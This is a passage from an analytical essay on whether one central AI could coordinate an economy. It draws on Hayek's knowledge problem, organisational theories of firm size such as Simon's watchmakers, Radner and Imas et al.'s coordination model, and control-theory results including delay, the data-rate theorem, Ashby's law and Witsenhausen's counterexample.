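Some knowledge is hard to collect because the people who have it can't put it into words. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and for a long time it seemed to set a firm limit on central control.

Machine learning gets around part of the limit by learning from what people do. *Labor as Capital* describes how AI firms ask a company for recordings of its best customer service staff and train a model to copy how they solve problems. The company can then use the model at every site. Nobody has to write down the rules the staff follow, or even know them.

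But a recording captures only situations that have come up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still do better in many rare cases, for which there is little data, but expect this advantage to shrink. Some knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A skill learned from last year's calls may be useful for years, but the centre needs fresh information every day to know that a particular customer is about to leave.

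A central AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add a little to what everyone knows when they work to understand their own circumstances. When AI agents give them tailored advice, they have less reason to do that work. The model illustrates a risk whose size in practice depends on whether AI systems can make the missing discoveries themselves.

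AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in fields such as marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with an AI that had learned those headquarters skills could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Making knowledge easier to copy therefore doesn't determine where decisions will be made, which in the model depends on how much the branches gain from joint direction.

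*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) applies Hayek to AI models themselves, citing him in support of using many specialised language models instead of one general model. Many of the researchers work for Martian, a company that builds software for choosing between models. The comparison with Hayek is loose, because his shipper knew something that nobody else had seen, whereas one company can store a thousand specialised models in the same building and read all their outputs. The paper also proposes a router that decides which model answers each question, and this router would itself centralise decisions.

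### When people respond to the plan

Faster computers have weakened the objection about computing. Where sensors can detect the relevant facts, they have weakened the objection about collecting data. Eliciting knowledge from people who have their own aims is still difficult.

Suppose a factory can make 100 lorries a year. The planner sets the target at whatever the factory reports it can make, and pays a bonus for beating that target. A manager who reports 80 and makes 85 gets the bonus, although the factory has made 15 fewer lorries than it could. A camera could count the lorries that leave the gate, but it would not show how many more the factory could have made. Shalizi considers such lies more serious than random errors in the data, and says there is no good mathematical way to deal with the lies.

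People can also meet a plan's targets without serving its purpose. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) discusses *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, and notes that a manager judged on quantity does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. But according to the review, the main weakness of the Soviet economy in the novel was a failure to get resources to the right places.

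A planner can sometimes set rules that give people no reason to lie. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders who know what the item is worth to them can't gain by bidding any other amount, unless they collude. A central AI could run millions of such auctions. It would then get its information through prices, much as Hayek recommended, and leave some of the choices to the bidders.

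Preferences raise a similar problem. The planning formula needs a value in its list v for every product in every place, and Shalizi doubts that any person or committee could supply more than arbitrary numbers. An AI could estimate these values from records of what people buy. Those records are informative because customers had to give up one thing to get another, and if the planner abolished that choice, it would lose its best source of data. Shalizi stresses that prices are also a flawed measure of what people want, because they give more weight to people with more money.

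The people a planner directs may also have AI. A factory manager could use it to work out what to report to the planner to get the easiest target, while the planner uses its own AI to look for false reports. The planner can't rely on past behaviour to predict the result, because each new rule gives people a reason to behave differently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise a version of this difficulty, which is that machines add to the number of situations other machines have to consider. A planner with a much better AI than everyone else might still have the advantage, but Goldfarb expects the technology to spread widely, and reports that 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024.

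How much of Hayek's argument applies to a single AI therefore depends on what the AI controls. Drivers, unlike traffic detectors and signals, have aims of their own. When a city's traffic computer changes the lights to relieve one road, some drivers switch to that road, and many let a navigation app choose their route.

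## The argument from the costs of coordination in organisations

Inside a firm, managers give instructions instead of setting a price for every task. A firm is in that sense a planned economy, and some firms are very large. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. The usual answer is that people who work together spend time on meetings, reports and corrections, and beyond some size this coordination cost outweighs the benefit of adding anyone else. Critics of a single superintelligence expect it to meet the same limit. Their argument applies to AI only if the cost comes from size itself rather than from human weaknesses.

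### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, a professor of administration and a pioneer of AI, told a story about two watchmakers in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain why complex systems so often consist of parts within parts. Hora and Tempus both build watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Tempus fits the parts together in one long sequence, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, but a phone call destroys only the one he is working on.

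If there is a 1% chance of a call at each step, Tempus gets through 1,000 steps in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora gets through ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

An exact count gives about half that. If each step succeeds with probability q, the expected number of steps needed to complete n in a row is

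(1/qⁿ − 1)/(1 − q).

This comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies, a ratio of nearly 2,000. Simon's ratio is higher because he counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average for an interrupted attempt, but most attempts run to the full ten steps. At one step a minute, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 hours, while Tempus would need more than four years without a break.

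The result depends heavily on how often the phone rings.

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,300,000 | about 1,170 |
| 0.1% | about 1,720 | about 1,120 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |

With no calls, Tempus is slightly faster because he has no units to join together. A computer can save its work, so an interruption need not lose much of it. For AI, hidden mistakes are a closer parallel to the calls. If one wrong step ruins a plan of 1,000 steps and would otherwise show only at the end, a system that tests the plan in blocks of ten has Hora's advantage.

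Simon was mainly interested in evolution. He argued that complex organisms can develop far sooner if there are stable intermediate forms, and he warned readers not to take the number seriously. The story is also about how to divide work, not who should be in charge, since Hora works alone and makes every decision himself. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, including those in which no part gives orders to another. A single intelligence could be built from parts in the same way as Hora's watch and still make all its decisions in one place.

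Near-decomposability, which Simon describes in the same paper, is more useful to the critics. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026), which an AI system drafted under its author's direction, summarises the idea. The parts of a nearly decomposable system behave almost independently over short periods, and over long periods each part depends only on the combined effect of the others. A sales office may hold conversations all day, for example, but only its total orders affect the factory that supplies it, so the factory manager needs to know only that total.

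A central controller of such a system can work from summaries, but it also gains little from making the detailed decisions. Simon observed that strongly linked parts usually sit close together, except where nerve cells or telephone wires allow strong links over long distances. Fast networks allow such links between distant computers, so the natural boundaries within an AI system may have little to do with where its machines are.

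### Adding up 10,000 reports

Producing summaries for a head office takes time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many processors it uses and by its delay, the time between receiving information and carrying out a decision.

Suppose a head office wants the total of 10,000 sales reports, and a processor needs one unit of time to read a figure and add it to a running total. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe Radner's fastest arrangement. The N reports are shared equally among P processors, and each processor adds up its own. The processors then form pairs, and one member of each pair adds the other's subtotal to its own, which halves the number of subtotals. They repeat this until one total is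 left. The delay is

N/P + log₂ P,

provided that N/P is a whole number and P is a power of two. When P is not a power of two, a processor without a partner waits for the next round, so the logarithm rounds up.

| Processors | Time to add own reports | Rounds of pairing | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14 | 15 |

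A hundred processors do the work nearly a hundred times as fast as one. Going from 100 to 5,000 makes it only about seven times faster, and most of the processors are idle after the first few steps. Adding another 5,000 makes no difference, because nearly all the remaining delay comes from combining subtotals.

The arrangement of the processors also affects the delay. Schulte and Grüner compare the fastest tree with a flat organisation, in which one top manager adds up everyone else's subtotals alone. With 100 subordinates the delay is 200 units, because the subordinates take 100 and the manager takes another 100. With 5,000 subordinates it is 5,002 units, of which the manager takes 5,000. Adding staff to a flat organisation therefore eventually slows it down.

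Schulte and Grüner also allow for mistakes. Their managers look for the best of several projects by comparing two at a time, and sometimes discard the better one. Suppose there are 16 projects and each comparison is right 90% of the time. By their formula, one manager who works through the list, keeping the preferred project each time, ends up with the best one about 46% of the time. Eight managers arranged in the fastest tree find it about 66% of the time. The tree does better because the best project has to survive only four comparisons, rather than as many as 15 on the list.

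One manager could run the same comparisons alone, as a knockout tournament. This would also take 15 comparisons and be right 66% of the time, as long as the manager could remember more than one project at once. The order of the comparisons makes the decision more accurate, and the extra managers only make it faster.

All of these arrangements end with one result in one place. Radner's model therefore shows that a single processor working through reports in sequence is slow, but it gives no reason to split up the final decision. The objection that one mind would have too much data to handle shows only that it needs many processors, which a large computer already has.

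Addition is unusually easy to share, however, because the order doesn't matter and a subtotal contains everything the next processor needs. A timetable for 10,000 lorries is harder to share, because a summary leaves out details that determine whether two lorries will block the same loading bay. The organisation then has to pass more data up the hierarchy or accept a worse plan.

Delay also affects how large an organisation should be. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, identify two informational advantages of size. A larger organisation can spread different risks, and it can share information and costs. But it also takes longer to process what it knows, so it acts on older information. This disadvantage is serious if the delay is fifteen working days but hardly matters if it is fifteen microseconds.

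### Lost instructions and scarce experts

Radner's processors carry out their instructions exactly, which employees don't always do. In a 1967 paper on the size of firms, Williamson argued that managers lose some control at each rank.

Suppose each rank carries out 90% of what the rank above intended and loses the rest to misunderstanding or to aims of its own. About 66% of the top manager's intention is left after four handovers, and 59% after five. Suppose also that a worker who did exactly what the top manager wanted would produce goods worth £100 a day, and that each worker costs £60 a day in pay and supervision. The firm then makes money with four handovers but loses money with five. With ten subordinates for each manager, four handovers are enough to direct 10,000 workers.

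If each rank carried out 99% instead, the firm could have up to 50 handovers, but with only ten it would already need more workers than there are people on Earth. A small improvement in how well instructions are passed down can therefore almost remove this limit, which matters for AI systems that can copy an instruction word for word.

Hierarchies can also benefit a firm by saving scarce attention. Luis Garicano showed in 2000 how a firm can do this by sending each task to the right rank (described in Imas, Koh and Legg, *Organizing Intelligence*, 2026). Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 calls a day, and ordinary staff can answer the 900 common questions. Only 100 calls then reach the experts. If each expert can handle 50 calls a day, the firm needs two experts, rather than the 20 it would need if every call went to an expert.

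This reason for having ranks depends on experts being scarce, so it is weaker for an AI that developers can copy. Ranks could still save money if the expert AI needed far more computing per question than a simpler one.

### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a model of how firms might change as AI improves. They separate two abilities that people often combine in one idea of intelligence. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, which the model represents by a score, y. In their main example, a firm with m workers, competence L and average coordination y has an output per worker of

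L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m).

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing the work, which rise quickly in a small firm and then level off. The next term represents what workers gain by building on one another's output. The last represents attention, which each worker has to spread over more colleagues as the firm grows.

When y is below 1, the strain on attention eventually outweighs the gains. Output per worker peaks where an extra worker adds as much through the division of work as they take away through coordination, which is where

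1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − y)/(1 + m).

Solving this for m gives the best size of the firm:

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

Competence doesn't appear in this formula because making every worker twice as competent doubles output at every size, which leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination does change the best size. For y = 0.75, the formula gives 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6.

| Coordination, y | Best size | Output per worker at best size, if L = 1 | Loss per worker at ten times that size |
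|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 1.4% |

The last column, calculated from the same output formula, shows that the best size matters less as coordination improves. At y = 0.75, a firm of 60 does much worse than a firm of six, but at y = 0.99, a firm of 1,740 does almost as well as a firm of 174. In the second case, the law, the need for backups or the distance between data centres could easily determine how large the firm becomes.

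If y is above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. The last two terms of the output formula combine into (1 + m)^(y − 1), which falls as the firm grows if y is below 1 and rises if y is above 1. Imas and colleagues call an AI with y above 1 supercooperative. Output per worker can still rise slowly with size. Once the benefits of dividing up the work have levelled off, making a firm a thousand times larger raises output per worker by only 7% if y is 1.01, but doubles it if y is 1.1.

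The model also shows how a team can beat a more capable individual. In it, a human coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a human writer scores the reverse. The firm needs both skills and is limited by the weaker one, so Imas and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives each person a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would beat any of these people alone, but a firm of its copies would still average 4 however many it added, so it would lose to a mixed team of the same size with the same coordination.

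In the example, six coders and six writers produce 165.3 units in two mixed firms of six, compared with 158.9 in one firm of twelve. Imas and colleagues then add two coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. The best firm size rises to seven, and two firms of seven produce 182 units. Although the coordinators would score lowest on any test of individual skill, they make the other workers more productive.

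AI changes this economy because firms can copy it for the price of the computing. If the AI's coordination is about the human average, the best size for an AI firm is about seven copies, even when the AI becomes better than every human at both tasks. If coordination rises above 1, nearly all production in a very large market moves to a single AI firm, while human firms can survive in smaller markets. As coordination improves further, the giant firm may need fewer copies, because it can supply every customer with less labour.

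Imas and colleagues stress that these results come from a theoretical model and are not forecasts. They think regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over in practice. They also call their formula a somewhat ad hoc choice that makes the numbers concrete.

In the example, each worker's coordination score stays the same whatever the size of the firm, but a real AI system might coordinate well with a hundred copies and badly with a million. Its score could then be above the threshold of 1 in a small trial and below it at the scale that matters. The model shows what would follow if AI stayed above the threshold, but it doesn't establish whether AI ever will.

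The model leaves open who gives orders inside a giant firm. The firm's copies could follow one central plan, work in semi-independent teams or trade with one another, so even the most concentrated outcome doesn't require a single mind in control.

### Whether AI copies escape the limits

Imas and colleagues name three human weaknesses that keep firms small. People have limited attention and memory, they lose detail when they pass on work, and they have their own careers and aims. Copies of one AI model might avoid all three problems because they run the same learned program, can hand over their complete working files and can pursue one objective.

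Genewein and colleagues make a similar claim about bandwidth, the amount of information that people or machines can exchange in a given time. They argue that low bandwidth typically limits centralisation among humans and often forces organisations to have many ranks. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, in a fairly literal sense, so a large organisation would need fewer layers of management. However, they don't conclude that central planning will win.

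The case for AI is most convincing on private aims. If AI managers had none, the losses between ranks that Williamson describes would shrink. Good managers would also be less scarce, because a developer could copy a good AI manager thousands of times. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, list the difficulty of replicating good managers among the reasons why large firms become less efficient. But if one copy is told to cut a factory's spending and another to improve its products, they can still block each other much as two human departments would.

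Bandwidth is only part of the problem of attention, because the copies also have to read what they receive. Suppose 100 copies each write 50,000 words of notes a day, and every copy has to know what all the others know. Each must then read about 5 million words a day, or about 500 million across the group. With ten times as many copies, each must read about 50 million words a day and the group about 50 billion, which is a hundred times as much reading in total.

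The number of possible pairs among n members of an organisation is n(n − 1)/2, so communication pathways multiply roughly with the square of n, which is slower than the "exponential" growth Xian and colleagues describe. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 copies and 499,500 among 1,000. Even this slower growth is a problem, because the available computing power grows only in proportion to the number of copies. If every copy reads everything, reading eventually takes up all of that power.

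The copies can avoid this by reading summaries, but summaries leave out details, and lost detail is one of the human problems that the copies were meant to escape. Waites argues that AI agents face limits much like those of people, because a language model can take in only a certain amount of text at a time. A complete set of working files is useful to a copy only if the copy can take it all in. Better models will take in more, so the limits of current systems are weak evidence about a superintelligence. However, a superintelligence may also produce more for its copies to read.

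The AI chief executive has the same difficulty. If it talks to 10,000 employees one after another, it is the single processor in Radner's model and takes 10,000 units of time. To talk to them all at once, it has to run 10,000 copies of itself, which then have to combine what they have heard. For a simple total, this takes 14 rounds of pairing. A hierarchy inside the AI has replaced the human middle managers. This hierarchy may be very fast, and it would be a small drawback of central control for questions that can be answered from subtotals. Questions that depend on how thousands of details fit together would take much more work.

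Dividing one large AI into separate companies would not remove these costs. Two systems that design the engine and the body of the same car have to exchange the same measurements whether they belong to one organisation or two, and if they have different owners they may also have to bargain. Coordination costs favour separate systems only where the work divides into parts that depend little on one another, or where a large organisation makes its members exchange information they don't need.

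Imas and colleagues treat whether AI will cross their threshold as an empirical question, and the early measurements they cite put current agents below it. Genewein and colleagues raise a further doubt about copies. Human groups do better than individuals partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they have different skills. Copying a model provides the parallel work, but it is still unclear how much a group of identical models can gain from diversity when only their instructions and working material differ. If they gain very little, an organisation of copies could grow very large on work that divides into similar pieces and still do worse than a small mixed team on a job that needs a skill the model lacks.

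## The argument from control theory: delay, bandwidth and local feedback

The dominance argument also depends on measurements reaching the centre without delay. On a real network they arrive late, and the system keeps changing in the meantime. Control theory gives formulas for how much this delay worsens control, how much data a centre needs and how quickly distant measurements lose their value. Other results favour central control, because good rules for controllers with partial data can be very hard to find.

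### Why old readings lose value

Suppose a controller is trying to keep some quantity at a target, such as the angle of a pole that it balances on a moving cart. A simple model of the deviation x from the target is

dx/dt = ax + u + noise,

where u is the controller's correction and the noise is a stream of small random pushes with intensity w. The number a describes what a deviation does if nobody corrects it. If a is positive the deviation grows, as a tilting pole tilts further. If a is negative it shrinks, as a warm room cools to the temperature outdoors.

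The controller gets a perfect reading of x, but the reading is T seconds old by the time the correction takes effect. This delay covers the trip to the centre, the computing and the trip back. The controller can allow for its own earlier corrections, but it can't know about random pushes since the reading. A push from s seconds ago has grown by a factor of exp(as), which multiplies its variance (its average squared size) by exp(2as). Adding up the pushes of the last T seconds gives an error variance of

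V(T) = w(exp(2aT) − 1)/(2a).

No amount of computing removes this error, so the average squared deviation can't fall below V(T).

With a = w = 1, a reading a tenth of a second old leaves an error variance of 0.11, and a reading one second old leaves 3.19. Now compare the centre with a cheap local sensor that has no delay but an error variance of 0.5. The centre is more accurate if its delay is 0.1 seconds and much less accurate if its delay is one second. For a local sensor with error variance s, the two are equally good at a delay of

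T = ln(1 + 2as/w)/(2a),

which is about 0.35 seconds here.

| Age of the reading | Deviations shrink (a = −1) | Deviations persist (a = 0) | Deviations grow (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 seconds | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 1 second | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.19 |
| 3 seconds | 0.50 | 3.00 | 201 |

*Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues* (Ornee and Sun, 2019) analyses the case in which deviations shrink on their own. As the delay grows, the error levels off at w/(2|a|), because the effects of old disturbances die away. A slow central controller is therefore a serious problem mainly for systems in which deviations grow if left uncorrected.

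The effect of a delay depends on how fast the system changes. If the growth rate a is 1 per second, a deviation grows to 2.7 times its original size during a one-second delay. If a is 0.001 per second, the deviation grows by only 0.1%, and a centre on the other side of the world could control the system.

*On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) describes cases in which an old reading gives a smaller error than a fresh one. For example, a traffic count from eight yesterday morning may predict traffic at eight today better than a count from seven today. This comes from relying on a single reading. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) explains that in linear systems with bell-curve noise, the error never falls as the data get older if the sensor sends a long enough run of measurements.

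A controller at the site can also combine both sources. If their errors are independent, the combined error variance is 1/(1/V + 1/s). With a one-second delay this is 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the local sensor alone and 3.19 for the centre alone. The centre can't match this, because the local reading is also out of date by the time it has reached the centre and a command has come back.

### How much data a centre needs

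Messages also have limited capacity. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of λ at each time step, and the controller can locate it only to within a range of width L. One step later the range is λL wide. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R equal parts of that range, which leaves a width of λL/2^R. The uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than λ, so the controller needs more than log₂ λ bits per step.

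A system with many parts has many patterns of deviation, each with its own growth factor, or eigenvalue. The data-rate theorem adds up their requirements:

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues, those with a size above 1. Several researchers proved versions of this for systems without noise, and others extended it to noisy systems, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts.

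If deviations double at each step at each of n separate sites, the centre needs more than n bits per step, while each local controller needs just over one. With a million sites and 100 steps a second, the centre needs more than 100 million bits a second. A single fibre-optic link can carry many times that. The load grows only in proportion to the number of sites, so for most systems the theorem is a weak objection to central control.

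The minimum only prevents deviations from growing without limit, however, and good control takes more. If random disturbances can widen the range by up to Ω at each step, the width settles at

L = Ω/(1 − λ/2^R).

For λ = 2, one bit per step is not enough. Two bits give a width of 2Ω, three give 1.33Ω and four give 1.14Ω. A few extra bits per site therefore bring the centre close to the best possible width, Ω.

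Unreliable links are a harder problem. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter proved that every unstable eigenvalue requires its own reliable stream of data. An adequate average rate is not enough, because an error keeps growing until the receiver corrects it. If no method of coding can rule out errors, the chance of a deviation larger than m falls at best as a power of m, so very large deviations are far more common than under a bell curve. A local controller with a short, dedicated wire may avoid this risk more easily than a centre that depends on a shared network.

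### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, described a more general limit, the law of requisite variety, in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Critics of central control often cite this law, and sometimes claim that it proves more than it does.

Suppose a regulator faces 12 possible disturbances and has three possible responses. Suppose also that, if the response stays the same, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. Each response then produces the desired outcome for at most one disturbance, so the regulator can deal with at most three of the 12. Whatever it does, there will be at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law is

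V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Ashby concluded that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can transmit. In one of his exercises, a general receives reports from ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits per letter, or 576,000 bits a day in total. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Even with perfect intelligence, his orders can counter no more than 360,000 bits of variety in the enemy's moves each day. Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was that of one man.

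Ten commanders who each dictated at the general's speed could counter ten times as much, and so could one general who dictated ten times as fast. Ashby wrote that the limit holds however the regulator is arranged internally, and that when several selectors share a task, their contributions add up to the total. The limit therefore depends on total capacity, and the law doesn't favour many regulators over one. It is a strong argument against a human dictator, who can't increase that capacity much, but a weaker one against an AI with a million channels.

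The law also has two qualifications that make regulation easier. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as its surroundings. Some systems, such as a well-insulated house, absorb disturbances without any response. A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons.

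Disturbances may also be less varied than they seem. If each of 10,000 houses could be hot or cold independently, there would be 10,000 bits of variety, but there may be little more than one bit if a single cold front reaches them all. Ashby thought that finding such patterns was often the only way to regulate a very large system with limited means. A centre is well placed to find them because it can compare all the houses.

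Finally, the basic law assumes that the regulator acts before the disturbance takes effect. Ashby treated slow regulators separately. Delay is an additional problem, even for a centre with enough capacity.

### Why distant measurements often matter little

A central controller may not need most of its data. In 2002 Bassam Bamieh, Fernando Paganini and Munther Dahleh studied systems that follow the same rule at every point in space, such as a long metal strip with identical heaters and thermometers all the way along. They assumed that a central controller had every measurement immediately. Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Communication Delays* that even the best such controller gives measurements a weight that eventually falls exponentially with their distance from the point being controlled.

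Let ψ be the temperature error at each point of the strip. Heat spreads at a rate d and leaks away at a rate c, so

∂ψ/∂t = d ∂²ψ/∂x² − cψ + u + noise.

The best setting for the heater at point x is a weighted sum of all the temperature errors. When heating effort is expensive compared with temperature errors, the weight on a thermometer at point y is proportional to

exp(−|x − y|√(c/d)).

The length √(d/c) is roughly how far heat spreads before it leaks away. If this is 10 cm, a thermometer half a metre from the heater has 0.7% of the weight of one beside it, and a thermometer a metre away has less than 0.005%. Thermometers within half a metre carry more than 99% of the total weight. In such a system, local controllers that exchange data with close neighbours can do almost as well as the best central controller.

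This result is a stronger argument against central control than a bandwidth limit, because even if the centre could receive unlimited data, most of it would be of little use. But the result depends on how the parts of the system interact. *Sparsity and Spatial Localization Measures for Spatially Distributed Systems* (2014) extends it from uniform systems to a wider class in which the links between parts weaken with distance. The result is not guaranteed for a banking network, where a failure in one country can immediately affect a bank on another continent.

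Designers also can't ignore all measurements beyond an arbitrary distance. Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues report earlier work in which ignoring measurements beyond too short a distance from the controller made the whole system unstable. They found that delay makes distant readings relatively more important. In the metal strip, heat spreads while a reading is delayed, so a thermometer further away can help to predict the temperature at the heater. Their model gives every reading the same delay, including the one at the heater. If local readings arrive first, the case for local control is stronger.

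### When more sharing makes control worse

*Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) examines networks where adding links slows every message, as can happen on a shared radio channel. One example is a ring of 50 units, such as clocks, whose values are meant to stay equal although random noise pushes them apart. Each unit compares its value with those of its n nearest neighbours on either side and corrects part of the difference.

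The table uses the paper's formula for near-optimal corrections to calculate the total variance of the units around their average. The noise intensity is 1, and the delay is one time unit when n = 1.

| Neighbours on each side | Delay stays the same | Delay grows in proportion to n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 2 | 195 | 390 |
| 3 | 131 | 394 |
| 24 | 75 | 1,800 |

If the delay stays the same, every extra link helps. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) likewise concludes that using all the measurements is best when the delay is constant. If the delay grows with n, the best arrangement has two neighbours on each side, and sharing with almost everyone is more than four times worse. If it grows more slowly, for example with the square root of n, more links are worthwhile.

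This result doesn't contradict the dominance argument, which assumes that extra messages never delay the others. The model's units are also too simple to remember old readings or predict what has happened since, and even a message from a neighbouring unit is delayed as long as the slowest one. A better controller could use nearby readings immediately and distant ones when they arrived. The model shows that wider sharing can do harm on a congested network, but the result would be different on a faster one.

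### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Dividing information between controllers can turn an easy problem into one that mathematicians have struggled with for decades. Hans Witsenhausen published the best-known example in 1968, and Lu and Li (2026) describe it in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*.

An object starts at a random position X₀, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An early controller knows the position exactly and can push the object, but pays k² times the square of the push. A late controller then sees the new position X₁ blurred by noise with a variance of 1. It tries to move the object to zero, and its own push is free. The aim is to minimise

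k² × E[(early push)²] + E[(final distance from zero)²],

where E stands for the average.

This is trivial for a central controller with both sets of data. Because it has the starting position, it can skip the penalised push and later move the object exactly to zero, so it incurs no penalty.

Separate controllers do worse. When k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the average cost is 25/26, or about 0.96, if the early controller does nothing and the late one has to estimate the position from its noisy view. The best linear rules, which make each push proportional to what the controller sees, reduce this only to 0.959. Witsenhausen instead had the early controller push the object to +5 if it started on the positive side and to −5 if it started on the negative side. The late controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, which it can nearly always do despite the noise. This lowers the average cost to about 0.404.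 Later researchers reached 0.167 by using more positions, according to figures in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025).

The early controller's push both moves the object and signals the object's position to the late controller. A central controller doesn't need such signals. When controllers are separate, the best action for one depends on how the others will interpret it, and the number of possible codes for signalling through actions is enormous. This problem is a continuous version of the difficulty that makes planning for separate agents NEXP-complete.

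Nobody has found a general formula for the best rules. Lu and Li claim to have proved where linear rules stop being optimal. They also claim to have proved that, beyond this boundary, no function in a very broad class of well-behaved functions exactly describes the early controller's best rule. For σ = 5, their formula puts the boundary at a k of about 1.98, which conflicts with the 2025 paper's treatment of k = 1 with σ = 5 as a case in which linear rules are best. Lu and Li's preprint dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

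The practical loss may be smaller than the mathematical difficulty suggests. Lu and Li describe work by Grover, Park and Sahai showing that fairly simple strategies come within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost, whatever the values of k and σ. The cost of linear rules, by contrast, can be any number of times higher than that of a good signalling strategy.

The example also lets the controllers communicate only through the object. With a perfect link, the early controller could report the starting position and the cost would fall to zero. But *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) argues that the core difficulty remains when the controllers have an external channel. Separate controllers can therefore avoid the problem only if the links between them are good enough.

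### When separate controllers are easy to design

How good the links have to be depends on how the controllers affect one another. In 1972 Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved that linear rules are optimal in problems like Witsenhausen's if each controller knows everything that any earlier controller knew whose actions affect what it sees. Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall later found a broader condition, called quadratic invariance, that applies to systems with continuous feedback.

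Let G describe how every action affects every measurement, and let K describe how the controllers turn measurements into actions. S is the set of designs that respect the limits on who can see what. *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) gives the condition as

KGK belongs to S for every K in S.

Read from right to left, KGK describes how one controller acts on a measurement it receives, how that action affects another measurement, and how the controller that receives the second measurement responds.

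Suppose the lights at junction A affect traffic at junction B, but B's lights don't affect A. Each junction's controller receives readings only from its own junction. A reading at A changes A's lights, which changes the traffic at B, which changes B's lights, even though B's controller doesn't receive the reading from A. KGK therefore contains a connection that S forbids, and the condition fails. If A sends its readings to B, S allows that connection and the condition holds, even if B sends nothing back.

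When the condition holds, a change of variables turns the search for the best linear design into a convex problem, in which any design that small changes can't improve is the best overall. Standard software can then find it. Without the condition, a search may stop at a design that is far from the best. Lessard and Lall (2013), in *An Algebraic Approach to the Control of Decentralized Systems*, call the general problem notoriously difficult.

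A system with delays can also satisfy the condition, provided that messages travel between controllers at least as fast as the effects of their actions. Vehicles might take a minute to drive from A to B, while a message takes a fraction of a second, so B's controller has A's measurements before the vehicles arrive. Many physical processes are slow enough for this, and in those cases separate controllers avoid the worst of Witsenhausen's problem.

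Quadratic invariance only makes the design problem manageable. The best separate controllers may still perform worse than a central controller with all the data. To compare the two, designers have to look at the delay and how far effects spread.

### Where each design has the advantage

Central control works best when the round trip to the centre is short compared with the time a deviation takes to grow, when actions in one place have strong effects far away, or when separate controllers would have to communicate through their actions. In rail timetabling, for example, a late train can disrupt connections hundreds of kilometres away, and a delay of a few seconds in the data makes no difference.

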